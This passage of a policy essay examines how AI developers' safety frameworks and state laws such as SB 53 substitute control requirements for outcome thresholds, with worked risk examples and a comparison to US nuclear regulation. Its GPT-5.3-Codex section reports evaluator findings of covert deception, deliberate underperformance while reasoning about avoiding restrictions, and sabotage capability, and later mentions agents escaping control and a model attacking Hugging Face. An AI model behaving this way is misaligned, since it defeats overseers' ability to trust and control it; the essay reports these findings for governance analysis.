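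Amendments weakened the bill before it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give an auditing industry time to develop. The auditors would have checked only whether companies followed their own protocols, so even these audits would have been procedural. The final law omits them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and meant that the assessments of internal use would no longer be public.

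Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions to find violations. The criticism is fair, and the first prominent complaint under the law came from a private watchdog that had read a system card. Proposals for licensed verifiers address this gap.

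In New York, Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Davis Polk reports that when she signed the final version, she said it aimed to hold the biggest developers accountable for "their safety and transparency protocols", meaning the developers' own protocols.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

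OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed all three of the company's main tests. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks in one test, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

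Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The dispute concerns the High cyber capability row of the Preparedness Framework's table. In that row, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the harm column, where it introduces the danger of a model getting past OpenAI's own monitoring. Long-range autonomy is roughly a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a person directing it.

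The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and argued that the safeguards were required because the model was High, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the condition about autonomy applied to the safeguards too. It called the wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

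Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had topped public rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since the harm requires a model that can act alone for a long time. But the wording supports the Midas Project's reading. A second table in OpenAI's framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any category. The cybersecurity row would add little if it carried the same condition. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber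 skills, but as lacking autonomy even though it admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy.

The answer mattered because OpenAI had already conceded part of the complaint. Its system for monitoring internal use checked the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI wrote that this did not protect against harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the clause applied, OpenAI had apparently not met it.

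None of this settled how dangerous the model was. The system card contains evidence on that question, and it is mixed:

- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model 0.88 out of 1 on tests of sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on inability.
- Apollo also found low but non-zero rates of covert deception, and cases in which the model underperformed on purpose while reasoning about avoiding restrictions.
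- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- The testing firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attack scenarios.

To turn this into a risk estimate, OpenAI would have had to judge how likely the model was to attempt something harmful inside the company, how likely it was to succeed despite the monitoring, and how much damage would follow. The public argument was about whether a control requirement applied. The Midas Project could have been right about the clause even if the model was safe, because a model with no inclination to misbehave does little harm without the extra protections. The model could also have been more autonomous than OpenAI's proxy tests indicated, even if OpenAI was right about the clause.

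California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on the complaint appears to have followed. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put the misalignment safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

### One framework or two

The complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI has since given that role to its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic similarly puts statutory definitions in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, xAI instead wrote California's definition of catastrophe into its main framework.

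A separate compliance document is useful because it lets a company cover the legal definition without changing its own, and keeps different jurisdictions' definitions from getting mixed up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. An attack that killed 500 people would be far below that level but ten times California's threshold.

The arrangement also affects which promises a state can enforce. The fourth violation is failure to comply with the "frontier AI framework". If a company designates a general compliance document as that framework, its more specific promises elsewhere may no longer be directly binding. A company that misled people about those promises could still violate the rule on false statements, but the Attorney General would have a harder case if the company openly admitted breaking one.

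### The case for an outcome duty

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* opposed the original New York bill because the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. Like Hochul's objection, this one has some merit, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had no numerical threshold to meet and could have faced a $10 million penalty for guessing wrong.

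But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness, such as when they decide whether a driver or a manufacturer was negligent. Legislators could also have kept the duty and made it more specific by requiring each company to state the probability of critical harm it would accept and prohibiting releases that exceeded it. Without such a duty, neither state's AI law gives the Attorney General a claim against a company that reports honestly and follows a weak framework, however dangerous its model is.

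Other laws may fill some of the gap. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law. SB 53 provides only for penalties, but the state is also seeking the surrender of profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices.

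*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI is a nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Much of the suit concerns missing safeguards and misleading statements, but a judge ruling on the nuisance claim may have to decide how much danger to the public is too much.

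## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most companies and legislators now specify how severe a harm has to be before their rules apply. None of the published frameworks and laws covered so far sets an acceptable probability for that harm, and under all of them the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are enough. They differ more in when they take mitigations into account, and in what happens when a developer has met its control requirements without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

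| Framework or law | Where the outcome is stated | Where mitigation enters | Who judges sufficiency | If the control is met but the outcome is not shown to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | "Acceptable levels" of risk, with no figure | Required Safeguards for each capability threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release allowed, except at the AI R&D-4 threshold |
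| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | In words, in the "strong argument" | Measures the argument will probably need, plus a promise to keep current protections | Anthropic, in some cases with its board and trust | Anthropic discloses the risk and weighs it against benefits, but usually need not stop |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, with no probability | In a Safeguards Report, after the capability rating | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | The group can object, and leadership can accept the risk anyway |
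| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | "Severe" harm, undefined | After the capability rating | An unnamed "governance function" | Release should wait, but weak security can pass if competitors' is similar |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | A list of catastrophic outcomes, with no probability | Partly in the Critical grade, then in example refusal scores | Meta's leadership | A separate assessment of residual risk should block release |
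| xAI (August 2025) | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion, used only to select requests | In the acceptance criterion itself | xAI, with no named body | The model passes |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Intolerable" risk, which each company defines | Inside the definition of the threshold | The company | Depends on how the company defined its threshold |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | In each signatory's own acceptance criteria | After the risk analysis | The signatory, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The signatory must not proceed, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model under the AI Act |
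| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | In whatever the company's framework describes | The company | No violation, if the company followed its framework and reported honestly |

Of the rules in the table, only the EU's let someone outside the company stop a release because the risk itself is too high.

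The severity figures also depend on the document's purpose. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths, according to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), while its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warns that a company can argue for a higher death-toll threshold to place its system in a lower risk class. That is a good reason to ask companies to justify the threshold, though a company that leaves out the probability has less need to change the number.

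### Five forms of conflation

The cases show five ways in which a control can take the place of an outcome threshold:

- One label covers two layers. Anthropic's first policy used "AI Safety Level" for a class of models and for the safeguards those models needed.
- A mitigation clause sits inside the threshold. The Seoul signatories call a risk intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and Meta rates some models Critical only if it cannot mitigate the risk.
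- A mitigation's score serves as the acceptance criterion. xAI did this with its refusal rate, and OpenAI's first framework did it with capability tests that it repeated on the safeguarded model.
- The sufficiency standard is blank. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" risk and Google has to reduce it to "an acceptable level", so the safeguards they approve end up defining those phrases.
- A legal duty attaches to the document. California and New York can penalise a company for departing from its framework, but not for the danger that remains when it complies.

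Using one label for both risk levels and mitigations can mislead even careful readers. GovAI describes the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's first policy as the required mitigations, while Kasirzadeh treats them as a ranking of the underlying catastrophic risk. The policy's text gives some support to both readings.

A blank standard is less serious than a bad criterion in one respect, because a conscientious panel can still fill it with a judgement about harm, but outsiders can't tell whether the panel did. Several companies have moved towards blank standards. OpenAI replaced its post-mitigation ratings with "sufficiently minimize", xAI replaced its two numerical limits with tiers it doesn't publish, and Anthropic replaced most of its Required Safeguards with an argument whose key word is "significantly". Each revision separated the layers better but made it harder for outsiders to show that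 a model had failed. Meta did the opposite in 2026, adding example scores to a standard that had previously been just "moderate" risk.

The state laws give developers more reason to use vague wording. The problem may spread, because Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and also requires developers to describe their own thresholds.

### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues published their assessment of twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 and later revised it. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one it covers in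 an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency across companies.

In the revised version, total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The rest scored below 10%.

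The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent. Its reviewers gave these marks for safety frameworks in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The bottom four companies had published no framework. xAI's grade is based on its August 2025 text, not the version that took effect at the end of June. The two assessments also aren't independent, because the institute used indicators developed by SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' earlier ratings. But the institute's reviewers did their own grading, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the results.

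These scores are good evidence about what companies have written down. The low marks on risk tolerance show that the outcome layer is mostly missing across companies with very different frameworks. Another criterion comes close to testing for conflation directly, because it measures whether a developer has justified the claim that its capability thresholds and matching controls keep risk within its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on it, with 50%, for linking its security levels to threats, while half of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

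The total scores are much less useful for judging conflation. Anthropic has the highest total mainly because of its scores on governance and risk treatment. On risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes tolerances and thresholds, it scored 21%, the same as xAI, although xAI's framework merged the layers much more clearly. xAI also scored 50% on one criterion for describing the catastrophes it wanted to avoid, though its test for release did not use that description. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good.

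Raters can also disagree about which layer a sentence belongs to. In a grading sheet from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries under "Setting a Risk Tolerance". In its July 2026 sheet, it listed the figure of one hundred deaths under that heading instead and moved xAI's benchmark limits to the row on putting a tolerance into operation. Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a measurable threshold for its deployment safeguards, though xAI's limit looks like one. The institute's later classification seems right, but a score based on the earlier one would have given xAI credit for conflating an outcome threshold with a mitigation.

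*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a better question for this purpose, which is whether clear causal pathways explain how following a framework would keep risks acceptable, and whether evidence supports them. A refusal rate alone would do badly on this test, however precise it was. The drawback, as the paper notes, is that graders would need expertise and would probably disagree.

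### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Google's comparison of its models with its competitors' models is an example of a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company use weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done are common. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its Required Safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. Stelling and colleagues found such a clause in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework but not in version 2.0. Meta's word "uniquely" has a similar effect. When OpenAI added its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

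These clauses loosen the control, and they also move the outcome threshold, as the invented model from the first section shows. That model would add 1.8 attacks a year without safeguards, and its developer tolerates 0.1, so the developer has to block about 94% of the uplift. Suppose a competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, which by itself adds 1.8 attacks a year, and nine tenths of the attacks that the first model would enable would now happen anyway. Without safeguards, the first model would add only 0.18 attacks a year to the new total, so its developer could reach 0.1 by blocking about 44% of the uplift.

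| | Before the competitor's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the first model would add without safeguards | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Uplift its developer must block | 94% | 44% |
| Attacks its developer may add | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacks the two models add together | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The developer's limit is still 0.1, but the developer now measures it from a baseline that includes 1.8 more attacks a year. If the limit was meant to set how much harm from AI is acceptable, the amount it allows has risen nineteenfold, to 1.9 attacks a year.

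The reasoning behind the clause is sound for a single developer making a single decision. In this example, keeping the stricter classifier would prevent only about 0.09 attacks a year, and it might block a lot of legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum has noted that fixed thresholds can put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

When several companies have the same clause, risk creeps up. Loosening safeguards may also be hard to undo. If the competitor later fixes its model and the first developer still blocks only 44%, the first developer's model will add one attack a year, ten times its limit. The first developer could avoid this by tightening its safeguards again, but it would have to notice the competitor's fix and accept the downsides of tightening.

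The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the pattern encouraged a race to the bottom. One complained that under these frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had a durable alternative. These criticisms apply to promises to pause as well as to safeguards. Anthropic's current policy improves on version 2.2 in this respect because it requires Risk Reports to acknowledge significant absolute risk, which the marginal figure leaves out.

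### The case for relying on controls

The best argument for controls is that developers can test them. Kasirzadeh compares catastrophic risk to other quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer these from indicators they can observe, which in AI are mostly test results, red-teaming and deployment conditions.

Outcome thresholds can take far longer to verify than mitigations. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident, from the record of attacks alone, that its model adds fewer than 0.1 attacks a year. Even with no attacks, it has to wait about 30 years, because at a rate of 0.1 the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), which falls to 5% at about *t* = 30. For a limit of one attack in a thousand years, the wait would be about 3,000 years, long after the model was obsolete. To be equally confident that a classifier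 misses fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, the developer needs to see it block 59 of them in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, and it could run that test in an afternoon.

Controls also make it clear to staff what to build. An engineer can work towards a classifier that withstands a certain number of hours of red-teaming, but has no obvious way to work towards 0.1 attacks a year. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old targets supports this, although those targets also put pressure on capability assessments. Companies can also borrow many controls from fields where they are already understood. Stelling and colleagues found that the best existing practices would score 74% for security measures but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that the methods needed for the latter may not exist yet.

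All of this supports having control requirements, and probably making most everyday decisions with them, but it doesn't show that meeting one makes the risk acceptable. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a measure's reliability (how consistent it is) from its validity (whether it reflects what it is supposed to measure). A good refusal test can be very reliable, but its validity as a measure of risk depends on who is attacking, what else they need, and whether the test requests resemble theirs. The calculation with 59 requests assumes that the developer can draw them at random from what future attackers will ask, which nobody can do. A sensible choice of 95% over 80% or 99.9% also requires some idea of the harm at each level.

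### What a list of controls leaves out

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, objects that developers list individual dangers but do not estimate the total risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about human extinction from AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay argues that developers should estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance of having no adequate mitigation, and the risk that remains after all available mitigations.

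Collman and colleagues use persuasion as their example. Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive models because the company did not understand the danger well enough, but the company also promised a compelling case that no threat it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. Not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. Collman and colleagues say Anthropic could reasonably have set persuasion aside by arguing instead that the chance of catastrophe was below some stated figure.

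The chance of failing to detect a capability matters more than one might expect. Suppose the developer in the invented example applies its 95% classifier only if tests show that the model is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that the tests miss it. The expected number of added attacks is then

0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.26 a year

This is well over twice the limit, although the classifier works as promised whenever the developer uses it. To stay within 0.1, the chance of a miss would have to be below about 0.6%. A developer that looks only at the classifier's score would not find this problem. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face and so did not monitor it.

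Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and the companies have since replaced all five. Some replacements answer part of the criticism, since Anthropic and OpenAI now have to assess residual risk, as do signatories of the EU Code. But the central objection still applies to what the public can read, because Anthropic gives its estimates in words, OpenAI doesn't publish its conclusion, and most of the assessments still cover one threat at a time.

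The essay is less convincing about what the numbers would achieve. It points out that NASA publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would halt. Engineers can base much of such an estimate on component tests and past flights, whereas an estimate of the danger from capabilities nobody has thought of would be almost entirely judgement. The essay accepts that the numbers may be guesses and argues for publishing them so that critics can attack them. It also predicts that an honest estimate would show that continued scaling is reckless. That may be right, but nobody has done the calculation, and the case for doing it doesn't depend on the prediction.

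A rough estimate can still be useful if the developer gives a range. Suppose the range in the example is 0.01 to 1 added attacks a year, against a limit of 0.1. That estimate is too imprecise to decide whether to release the model, so readers would know the decision rested on something else, such as the expected benefits or a willingness to take the chance. If the range were 0.5 to 5, even the lowest figure would be five times the limit, and the developer would have to withhold the model or improve its safeguards despite the uncertainty.

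## Ways to keep the layers apart

The most direct way to avoid conflation is to write down the outcome threshold first, then work out which capabilities and safeguards are compatible with it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this for AI, and US nuclear regulators have done something similar since the 1980s. But each step needs an estimate of risk, and for AI those estimates are still poor.

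### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define "risk thresholds", which are outcome thresholds in the sense used here, and use them to set capability thresholds. They describe three steps:

1. Define the risk threshold, including which harms count and over what period.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's capabilities to the harm. Nobody can map every route, so a company may have to start with a few key scenarios.
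3. Find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and a model that crosses it needs those safeguards.

In the invented example used earlier, 200 people a year attempt an attack and the developer tolerates 0.1 added attacks, so an unguarded model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.1 ÷ 200, or 0.05 percentage points. Above this first capability threshold, the developer must add its classifier. The classifier blocks 95% of the uplift, so the second threshold, which applies to a model with the classifier, is twenty times as high, at 1 percentage point. The model in the example adds 0.9 points, so the developer may release it with the classifier but not without.

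If attempts rise to 2,000 a year, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten and the model exceeds them. The developer has to revise its capability thresholds, but critics can check the revision against a limit that hasn't changed. They could not do this when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025.

Deriving thresholds this way could also loosen some rules. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold set on that basis may be too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

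### Why the estimate shouldn't decide alone

Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to release or withhold a model based on a risk estimate alone. One reason is the lack of accident data, which the Frontier Model Forum also cited. Another is that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

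A binding limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make such estimates easy to defend. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, so that none of them estimates the total.

Like the Forum, Koessler and colleagues would therefore base most decisions on capability thresholds for now. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Companies could rely more on the estimates as they improved.

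The proposal is sensible, but it would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimates seem unreliable. The company would know that it was departing from its risk limit, but outsiders would see only the capability threshold, as they do now, unless the company also had to publish the departure.

Many industries use two limits instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule gives companies a reason to add safeguards even when the risk is already tolerable, though critics call it vague. For example, a developer whose model adds 0.09 attacks a year could stop there under a single limit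 of 0.1, but with a second limit below 0.09, it would have to adopt a better classifier if one were cheap.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes safeguards in the same calculation through its paired indicators, mentioned in the first section. Any two of these values determine the third: the tolerance, the threshold for the risk indicator (usually a score on a capability test), and the level the control indicator must reach once that threshold is met.

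The paper illustrates this with a fictional pair. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 on RAND's scale of security for model weights, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The example leaves out the steps in between, but some invented figures can supply them. Suppose that only thieves could misuse the model, and that experts have estimated how likely a thief would be to cause that much damage within a year:

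| Score on the hacking test | Chance that a thief causes $500 million in damage | Highest tolerable chance of theft per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 2% |

The last column is the 1% tolerance divided by the middle column. A developer that can't get the chance of theft below 5% must keep its model's score at 60% or lower. According to the paper, this will probably be the usual situation, because few mitigations exist for the most serious risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. A developer that can't reach the required level of control must pause development.

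RAND's level 3 is not a probability, so someone must still estimate how often thieves would defeat it. The test score must also be linked to harm. The paper suggests structured surveys of experts, who could be asked, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A benchmark of such tasks would have a clearer real-world meaning than most existing ones. Developers are still far from this. Stelling and colleagues describe one framework that lists benchmarks but doesn't say what score on any of them would require mitigation.

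The paper applies the tolerance to all threats combined. In the table, theft takes up the whole 1%. If the developer also sells access to the model, misuse by customers needs its own pair of indicators and its own share of the tolerance. If each threat gets half, the highest tolerable chance of theft at a score of 60% falls to 2.5%. The developer should also watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using AI more often, which could reveal a rise in attempts that no test of its classifier would show.

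The scheme is weakest for models that might cause harm on their own. Above a certain level of capability, the paper calls for developers to have "assurance processes" that give positive evidence of safety, but it acknowledges that none had provided strong guarantees by early 2025. A developer could specify the tolerance and the capability score for this threat, but would have no adequate control to pair with them. Anthropic's "strong argument" wording has the same problem and also gives no number for the tolerance.

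Engineers in other industries already derive control requirements from tolerable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how much a protective system must reduce a risk. Level 1 means a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the invented example, the developer must cut added attacks from 1.8 to 0.1, a factor of 18, so it needs level 1. With 2,000 attempts, the factor is 180, so it needs level 2. A classifier that misses 5% of the uplift reduces risk by a factor of 20, which is enough only in the first case. The analogy is imperfect because attackers will look for the cases the classifier misses.

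### How US nuclear regulators tie substitutes to a goal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once had much the same problem as AI developers. The law required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators relied on conservative assumptions and several layers of protection, without quantifying the residual risk. They had no method for quantifying that risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two official inquiries recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives better.

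The NRC's 1986 policy set two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of rival ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
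- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

These are outcome thresholds, because they don't refer to any part of the reactor or any safeguard. But an inspector can't observe a 0.1% increase in cancer risk, so regulators also use measures of events at the reactor. One is the frequency of core damage, for which Kadak (2008), in lecture notes for a course at MIT, gives a limit of once in 10,000 reactor-years. Another is the frequency of large early releases, meaning releases of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. Kadak lists both as "subsidiary goals".

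A short calculation shows how core damage can stand in for cancer risk. Kadak's figures put the annual risk of dying from cancer at about 2 in 1,000, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, a plant stays within this objective as long as each accident gives the average person nearby no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer:

1/10,000 × 2% = 2 in a million

Engineers can check whether 2% is realistic by modelling the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. Their answer is a sufficiency claim. If it proves wrong, regulators can tighten the limit on core damage without changing the health objective.

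In 1987, the NRC's expert advisory committee proposed ranking the criteria explicitly:

| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two goals in words |
| 2 | The two 0.1% health objectives |
| 3 | A large release less than once in a million reactor-years |
| 4 | A core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release in fewer than one in ten core melts |

The committee also wanted a level-four measure of how well staff ran the plant, but nobody had developed one. The numbers in the last two rows don't quite match, because a plant that only just met level four would have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as level three allows. The committee called its one-in-ten figure a minimum, however, and US regulators now generally use once in 100,000 years as the benchmark for large early releases. Listing the criteria in order makes such mismatches easy to find.

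The NRC has also resisted turning a substitute into a goal. Its 1983 trial policy included a limit on core melts, but made it subordinate to the health objectives and open to revision as knowledge improved. The final policy left it out. NRC staff later considered making core damage frequency a fundamental goal, and in 2000 the commissioners rejected a proposal to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal. The proposal was reasonable, because a meltdown can damage public confidence even if it hurts nobody outside the plant. But public confidence would be a second outcome to protect, and regulators could state it separately.

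The commissioners also insisted that the goals were "goals" and not limits. The NRC judges plants mainly by whether they follow its regulations, and uses the goals to judge whether the regulations are good enough. The advisory committee had recommended this approach, with risk estimates for a sample of plants as a check. AI regulators could do the same, judging each model by whether it meets the rules and using an outcome threshold to judge whether the rules are adequate. Under this approach, as under California's SB 53, an operator that follows the rules commits no violation even if the risk is too high. But the NRC writes the rules itself, whereas SB 53 leaves this to the company.

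Aviation regulators apply a limit on failures more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration says failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers and regulators could adopt the nuclear ranking as it stands, but supplying the numbers would be much harder. Reactor engineers also had little experience of meltdowns, but they could break one down into smaller failures and estimate the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that this method assumes people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They can't do this for general-purpose AI, because it has so many uses and its failures can be hard to recognise.

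Adversaries add to the difficulty because they look for whatever a developer has left unprotected, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because somebody has studied the backup system. Even for nuclear plants, the NRC's advisers named sabotage in 1980 as one reason it would be hard to demonstrate very low rates of core melt.

Most risk models describe one attack route against a fixed set of defences, but attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. An estimate made at release may therefore be out of date long before people stop using the AI model.

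Finally, the NRC can draw a circle around a nuclear plant and compare the risks that people inside it face. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, so whoever sets the threshold has to choose the population as well as the number.

### What risk models can estimate now

Jackson and colleagues compare two main methods, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis, mostly about cyberattacks and weapons. The scenario method of Murray and colleagues combines expert estimates for each step of an attack. The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a set threshold. The network can show how one step depends on another, but a standard one can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack, and it can require a very large number of probabilities.

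Most current risk models ignore dependence between the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can do each one. If the three abilities are independent, the chance that it can do all of them is 0.8%. If they all depend on the same underlying skill, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times higher. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities probably rise together, so assuming independence could make a dangerous model look safe.

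Many current estimates may also be only lower bounds, because they cover a few scenarios out of a vast number. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe. They can still help show that a system exceeds a limit. If the scenarios a developer has modelled add up to 0.3 attacks a year against a limit of 0.1, adding more scenarios can't lower the total, so the developer has a strong reason not to release. If they add up to 0.06, the developer has learned little about whether the total is within the limit. This assumes that the estimates for the modelled scenarios aren't too high.

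Risk models are more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating total harm. Two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still both show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour running several models side by side, as climate scientists do, and using differences in their results to help identify which assumptions matter most. Developers can already use such models to choose between safeguards, but not yet to establish that the chosen safeguards are enough.

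Researchers can check some parts of a risk model, even though they can't check its totals against catastrophes that haven't happened. For example, they can measure how much better novices do at a hacking challenge with an AI model than without it, and compare the result with the assumption in the risk model. Historical comparisons may get harder as more attackers use AI, because fewer attacks will show what people can do without it.

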